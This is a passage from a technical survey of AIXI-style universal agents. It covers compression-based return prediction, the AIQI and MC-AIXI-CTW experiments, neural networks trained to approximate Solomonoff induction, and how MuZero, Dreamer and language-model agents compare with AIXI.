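For example, suppose the return after moving up has been 1 in half of past cases and 0 in the other half. If the current screen is three times as probable under the model trained on screens that preceded a 1 as under the model trained on screens that preceded a 0, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.75.

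These estimates provably converge to the true values for a fixed policy in a Markov decision process, as long as the compression models converge and the policy keeps returning to every state. In a test on blackjack, the error fell towards zero over 100,000 games, which is consistent with this. An agent that uses the estimates to improve its play changes its policy as it learns, so the proof does not apply to it.

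The method still worked on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Agents trained for 2 million steps, about 37 hours of play, and predicted the return over about the next 5 seconds. They averaged −0.09 points over their last 50 games with the general-purpose compression algorithm Lempel–Ziv, and 3.29 with a model that counts small patches of the screen. The standard errors were about 2 points, so these two results hardly differ. Agents using a third model, based on logistic regression, averaged −17.87. The agent learned to play almost perfectly with SkipCTS, a more sophisticated relative of context tree weighting.

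The same SkipCTS model worked poorly for planning. When Veness, Bellemare and colleagues used it to simulate futures for a Monte Carlo tree search, their best agent never scored above −14 at Pong and did no better than random play at two other Atari games, Q\*bert and Freeway. It also used orders of magnitude more computation. A model can be accurate enough to recognise promising situations but not accurate enough to simulate the game. The researchers warn against drawing general conclusions from a few games, but the result suggests why a faster computer alone would not be enough to scale up MC-AIXI-CTW.

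To predict returns, the method needs a separate model for every combination of action and possible return. This is manageable in Pong, where few points are scored in 5 seconds. But with discounting, the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the horizon. AIQI, the model-free agent from the previous section, limits this number by rounding the returns.

### The AIQI experiments

Kim and Lee built AIQI-CTW, a computable version of AIQI that uses context tree weighting to predict returns, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They ran each experiment with eight random seeds and plotted average reward against computing time. AIQI-CTW did better on all three games because it doesn't search, so it takes much less time over each action.

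The comparison shows an advantage on a small budget. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW much less search and experience than Veness and colleagues had needed for near-optimal play:

| Game | Simulations per action, 2011 | Simulations per action, 2026 | Steps, 2011 | Steps, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 5,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 250 | 200 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
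| 4 × 4 grid | 500 | 40 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI-CTW had 100,000 steps in each game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

The runs also don't test AIQI's optimality theorem, because their settings fall outside it. With γ = 0.9, the exploration rate of 0.01 would correspond to a margin of ε = 1, which every policy meets. The agent inserted returns as often as possible, without the longer period that the proof requires, and nothing guarantees that suffix trees can represent the distribution of the agent's own returns. The games also suit the method unusually well. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent predicts its total score over four rounds, which can take only nine values, from −4 to 4, and Kim and Lee used nine return levels.

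## Evidence from neural networks and practical reinforcement learning

The programs in the previous section average over suffix trees, so they can only learn patterns in the most recent bits. Neural networks can represent far more, and researchers have begun training them to predict as Solomonoff's mixture would. The strongest practical agents combine learned models, search and reinforcement learning. Their designers mostly worked without reference to AIXI, but the agents can be compared with it part by part.

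### How training on samples produces a Bayesian mixture

A predictor's log loss on a symbol is −log₂ of the probability it gave that symbol. If a symbol follows a given string in a fraction f of cases, the average loss is lowest when the predictor gives the symbol probability f. Training a network to reduce log loss therefore moves its predictions towards the frequencies in the data.

Suppose half the training sequences come from the fair coin of the first section and half from the two-headed coin. Of every 16 sequences, all eight from the two-headed coin start with three heads, but on average only one of the eight from the fair coin does. Eight out of nine sequences that start with three heads therefore come from the two-headed coin, and the next flip is heads in 17 out of 18 cases. The exact Bayesian mixture gives the same probability. Nobody has to tell the network which coin produced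 a sequence or program Bayes' rule into it. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it reads. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the work of the Bayesian calculation is done in advance, during training.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) traces the general result to 2019 work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues. The result holds for any distribution over tasks if the network can represent the mixture and training finds the best weights. Neither condition holds exactly in practice.

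Replacing the coins with random programs gives Solomonoff's mixture. Its exact probabilities are uncomputable, but one can sample from it by running random programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) turned this sampling into a training method. They limited program length, running time and output length because random programs may run forever. The truncated prior approaches Solomonoff's as these limits grow.

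### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote their generator in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, looping and printing. Each program had 200 memory cells, ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols.

Only about one in 5,000 random programs printed anything but a regular pattern. Fitting the sampling probabilities to the more interesting programs raised their share 137-fold, to 2.5%. The researchers proved that a bias of this kind keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, chiefly that every program remains possible. The bias makes sampling practical, but the biased prior is Solomonoff's prior for a different reference machine, so the designer is again choosing a reference machine. The reported networks had trained on programs sampled without this bias.

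The team tested five kinds of network in three sizes, training each on 64 million sequences. One kind was the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and the largest transformer had only six layers. Larger networks generally did better.

The clearest result came from data generated by random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer. The largest transformer matched it, with nearly identical predictions even on single sequences. For random programs there is no exact answer to compare with, so the team used an upper bound on Solomonoff's loss, which was the length of the program that printed the sequence, with redundant instructions removed. Each instruction costs log₂ 7 bits, or about 2.8, so a 20-instruction program costs about 56 bits. All the networks beat this bound without seeing the programs. But Solomonoff's mixture also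 counts every other program that prints the same sequence, so its true loss may be far lower. Beating the bound shows that the networks learned something substantial, but it doesn't measure how close they came to the ideal.

The evidence of transfer is weaker. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. On suffix-tree data, the networks scored well compared with a predictor that guesses uniformly, which is a weak baseline.

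All these tests used sequences of the training length, 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers' error rose rapidly after step 256, often to ten times that of other networks, while LSTMs, an older recurrent design, held up best. Context tree weighting has no such length limit. Solomonoff's theorem bounds the total error over an endless sequence, and a predictor that breaks down at step 257 can't satisfy such a bound.

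In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replicated the approach with a different generator, which passes random characters through neural networks with random weights. The networks add structure that a model can learn. Bloem illustrates the idea with two monkeys, one typing at random on a typewriter and the other typing programs into a computer. The second will produce Shakespeare's plays sooner, because a program that generates the plays is shorter than the plays themselves.

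Without any training on real data, Bloem's transformer predicted six simple test datasets better than chance, and it improved with scale. On some of the datasets it beat a simple model that predicts the next character by counting what has followed the last few. On others the simple model won, even though Bloem had built some of the test data so that a better prediction method exists. Further training on real data, including language and code, converged faster and generalised better than it did without this preparation.

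### Running a program and finding one

A network could fail at universal prediction because it can't carry out general computations, or because training doesn't find the right ones. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against the first explanation. They trained a small transformer to execute random programs in MicroPy, a simple language that can express any computation. The network writes out each step, and a procedure called PENCIL keeps the working text short enough for it to read. After training, the network correctly ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles.

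But Xu and colleagues give the network the program, whereas Solomonoff's predictor has to infer programs from their output, which is harder. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found an obstacle to such inference using a training objective they designed to favour networks with short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find it.

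### Language models as compressors

Any predictor can serve as a lossless compressor, because a symbol to which it assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used this to test language models on data unlike their training text. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a model with 70 billion parameters, trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size and audio to 21.0%, compared with 61.7% and 30.3% for the specialised formats PNG and FLAC. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters compressed text to 17% but more than doubled the size of the images.

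The large model had evidently learned to recognize unfamiliar patterns from context. But it doesn't compress the data if its own size counts too, as program length does in Solomonoff's prior, because its weights take up about 140 times as much space as the gigabyte of test data. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers can compress several types of data well after training on them, but generally transfer poorly to new types.

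A more direct test is to check a model's forecasts for inconsistencies. A Bayesian predictor's current forecast for a coin must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next flip, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. After three heads, the two-coin mixture gives heads a probability of 17/18. Another head would raise this to 33/34 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, and weighting these by 17/18 and 1/18 gives 17/18 again. Falck and colleagues tested leading language models of the time on data where order doesn't matter and found systematic violations of this rule. The models were therefore not exact Bayesian predictors, though they could still approximate one.

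*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects even the weaker description and argues that self-improvement will require building symbolic models. The compression results don't settle this dispute, because a model can use general patterns without weighing programs by their length.

### What a small training error can hide

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds if training stops slightly short of the optimum. It considers a predictor whose total log loss exceeds that of the exact mixture by at most η bits. If environments appear in proportion to their prior weights, the extra squared error is at most η · ln 2 on average. In a single environment of weight w, it can be of order η/w.

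The proof uses a deterministic environment whose weight in the mixture is 2⁻³⁰, and whose first few symbols also have probability 2⁻³⁰ under the mixture. The predictor copies the exact mixture, except that after those symbols it gives even odds for each of the next N. This adds at most N · 2⁻³⁰ bits to its average loss, because those first symbols almost never come up. If the added loss can be at most η = 0.01 bits, N can be about 10.7 million. In this environment, the predictor has a squared error of 1/2 at each of those N steps, while the exact mixture's total error is at most about 21.

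The choice of reference machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for the exact mixture. For the exact mixture, a 10-bit interpreter between two machines adds at most about 7 to the bound on total error. If an approximate predictor is trained under one machine's prior and is then used in environments drawn from the other's, the average bound contains η multiplied by as much as 4¹⁰, or about a million.

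Li and Teng built the bad predictor on purpose, and their theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training produces one. But the theorem does mean that a good average score can't rule one out. They also derive a remedy, which is to reserve part of the training data for rare but important tasks. If such tasks make up 1% of the data, the error bound for them depends on that 1% rather than on how rare they were originally.

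The averages are taken over environments and sequences that the agent does not choose. But its own actions can take it into situations that were rare in training, where the average guarantees little about its performance.

### Systems that learn a model and plan with it

Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, as Kim and Lee note. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known exception. It learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being told the rules, and it chooses moves by tree search in its learned model. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learns a video model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then improves its policy inside that model. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the game after learning only from recordings.

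The table compares these systems with AIXI and with a typical language-model agent. Developers pretrain such an agent on text, tune it by reinforcement learning and let it reason in writing before it acts.

| | AIXI | MuZero | Dreamer 4 | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | Every environment a program can approximate from below | What one network can represent | What one network can represent | What one network can represent |
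| Prior | Program length | Network design and training method | The same, plus recorded play | The same, plus mostly human text |
| Uncertainty about the world | Exact weight for each hypothesis | One learned model | One learned model that samples possible futures | Implicit in predictions from context |
| Planning | All futures up to the horizon | Selective tree search before each move | Practice in imagined futures, no search when acting | Written reasoning of variable length |
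| Exploration | Whenever the plan values it | Random noise during training | None in the Minecraft experiment | Mostly during reinforcement learning |
| Memory | The whole history | Recent positions or frames | Recent video | Context window and saved notes |
| Fresh starts | None | Every game | Every episode | Usually every task |

MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and the agent's own likely moves, but unlike AIXI's, it doesn't have to predict what appears on the screen. The original version's search also doesn't branch on different percepts, so it can't represent the best plan in the two-lever problem, which was to try B and go back to A if B gave no reward. Its value estimates have to account for the benefit of learning about B, and they can do so only if MuZero has already encountered many similar pairs of levers.

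Training on many related problems can teach a network to explore well. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on simple lever problems and obtained policies that matched the Bayes-optimal ones. A larger agent called AdA learned new tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world within a handful of attempts, about as fast as people do. These are the closest practical counterparts to AIXI's exploration without a bonus. But the networks acquired the skill over a vast number of separate training episodes, each starting afresh, and AIXI can't practise this way because it has a single endless history.

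Chess offers a way to measure how much planning a network can learn in training. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on 530 million positions to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong chess engine that uses search. The transformers then played without searching. The figures come from the review by Genewein and colleagues, who caution that the systems differ in their training and inputs.

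| Player | Search at each move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, following its move predictions | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, following its value estimates | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.4% |

The transformer solved as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 points lower, which gives it an expected score of only about 27% in games between them. Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's rating. Most of the test positions were new to the transformer, so memorization doesn't explain its strength. But its skill did depend on Stockfish, which used search to produce the training data.

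### From predicting text to acting

A model trained on others' behavior can draw the wrong conclusion from its own actions. Suppose a network learns from recordings of an expert who knows which of two doors hides gold and always opens that one. If the network can't see where the gold is, it may pick the left door at random and then predict with high confidence that the gold is there, because the expert's choice of door was excellent evidence in the recordings. Ortega and colleagues call this a causal delusion. Joint AIXI makes the same kind of inference from its own button press, but ordinary AIXI does not.

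Reinforcement learning can correct such errors because it trains the model on the results of its own actions. Ortega has also proposed a version of Solomonoff induction in which only the world's responses change the weights, though nobody has tested it in practice.

Early tests of language models as agents went badly. LMAct, a benchmark by Ruoss and colleagues, gave leading models up to a million tokens (word fragments) of expert demonstrations in six tasks. Models that could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly still played it poorly, and more demonstrations often didn't help. BALROG, a set of six game environments, produced similar results. In early 2026, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* described interactive performance as still brittle.

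By autumn that description no longer fitted much of what these systems did. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, lists AI-generated results including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. AI systems also translated a codebase of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. They found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let a user gain extra privileges, and drafted the patches.

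These achievements make it hard to argue that general ability requires anything like an explicit sum over programs. They are weaker evidence about the setting AIXI was defined for. In most of these tasks, a proof checker or a test suite can reject a failed attempt, and the system can then try again. AIXI has only one lifetime, in a world that may contain traps, and a system can excel at mathematics without ever facing that problem.

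The results also do not show how a trained model would compare with AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair test would compare a finished language model with an AIXI that has already processed the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks widens towards all computable ones, and nobody can run a comparison that broad.

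### The case that pretraining plus planning resembles AIXI

*From AGI to ASI* connects current practice with the theory in two steps. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a universal agent can use a predictor for most of its work, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' method suggests that minimising log loss could, in principle, bring a predictor to the universal limit. On this view, pretraining on a vast range of text would be a limited version of AIXI's learning, while search, reasoning time and the software that lets a model act would supply the planning.

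Genewein and colleagues claim only that this lends "some theoretical justification" to the current approach. They call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and they leave open how closely today's agent software, or tuning by reinforcement learning, matches AIXI's planning. They also acknowledge that the theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which isn't enough by itself to build a modern engine.

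Both steps are weaker than this summary suggests. Self-AIXI's original convergence proof depends on the disputed assumption about its self-model, and the later proofs require endless random exploration and a grain of truth. AIQI can also fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour, which is what pretraining text records. The theorem about log loss assumes a perfectly trained predictor, and Li and Teng's result shows how much a near-perfect one may lose in rare environments.

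Human text also differs from the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people write about the problems they want solved, while random programs almost never involve such problems. Their universality theorem allows a bias towards useful programs, but only if every program has nonzero probability. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* acknowledges that even very large collections of human data don't cover the output of all computable programs. It also leaves open whether models succeed on new tasks because their training data were broad, which would support the comparison with Solomonoff induction, or because the network's design happens to favour the right patterns, which would not.

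### When the world is bigger than the agent

AIXI has room for every hypothesis, so it can keep refining the same set of beliefs. A real agent has limited memory and may have to discard something useful to store something else. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 1,000 flips, then 10% of the time for the next 1,000, and keeps alternating. An agent that can store only one fixed estimate does best with 0.5, which is always off by 0.4. If it keeps a running average of the last 50 flips, its estimate is typically off by only about 0.04, except shortly after each switch. With more memory, it could learn the cycle and wouldn't need to keep adjusting. How much an agent must keep learning therefore depends on its capacity as well as its environment.

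Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, argue that every real agent is smaller than its environment. They model the agent as a finite part of an environment that can carry out any computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid where simple rules turn cells on and off. However much the agent grows, the grid around it is still larger. Adding memory helps the agent but can never put it in AIXI's position.

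They also propose a goal called interactivity. An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complex but remains predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning scores lower than one that continues, and the agent's capacity limits its score. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity. The simpler deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

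The result about learning forever depends heavily on that goal, which rewards an agent for continuing to find new things it can learn to predict. An agent that seeks an ordinary reward may occupy a small part of a vast world where one fixed policy is good enough, and the theorem doesn't show that it should keep adapting. The premise is harder to dispute. A language model with fixed weights adapts only through its context and any notes it keeps, and Genewein and colleagues name continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as practical weaknesses of today's models. AIXI's theory offers little help with continual learning, because an agent that remembers its whole history never has to decide what to forget.
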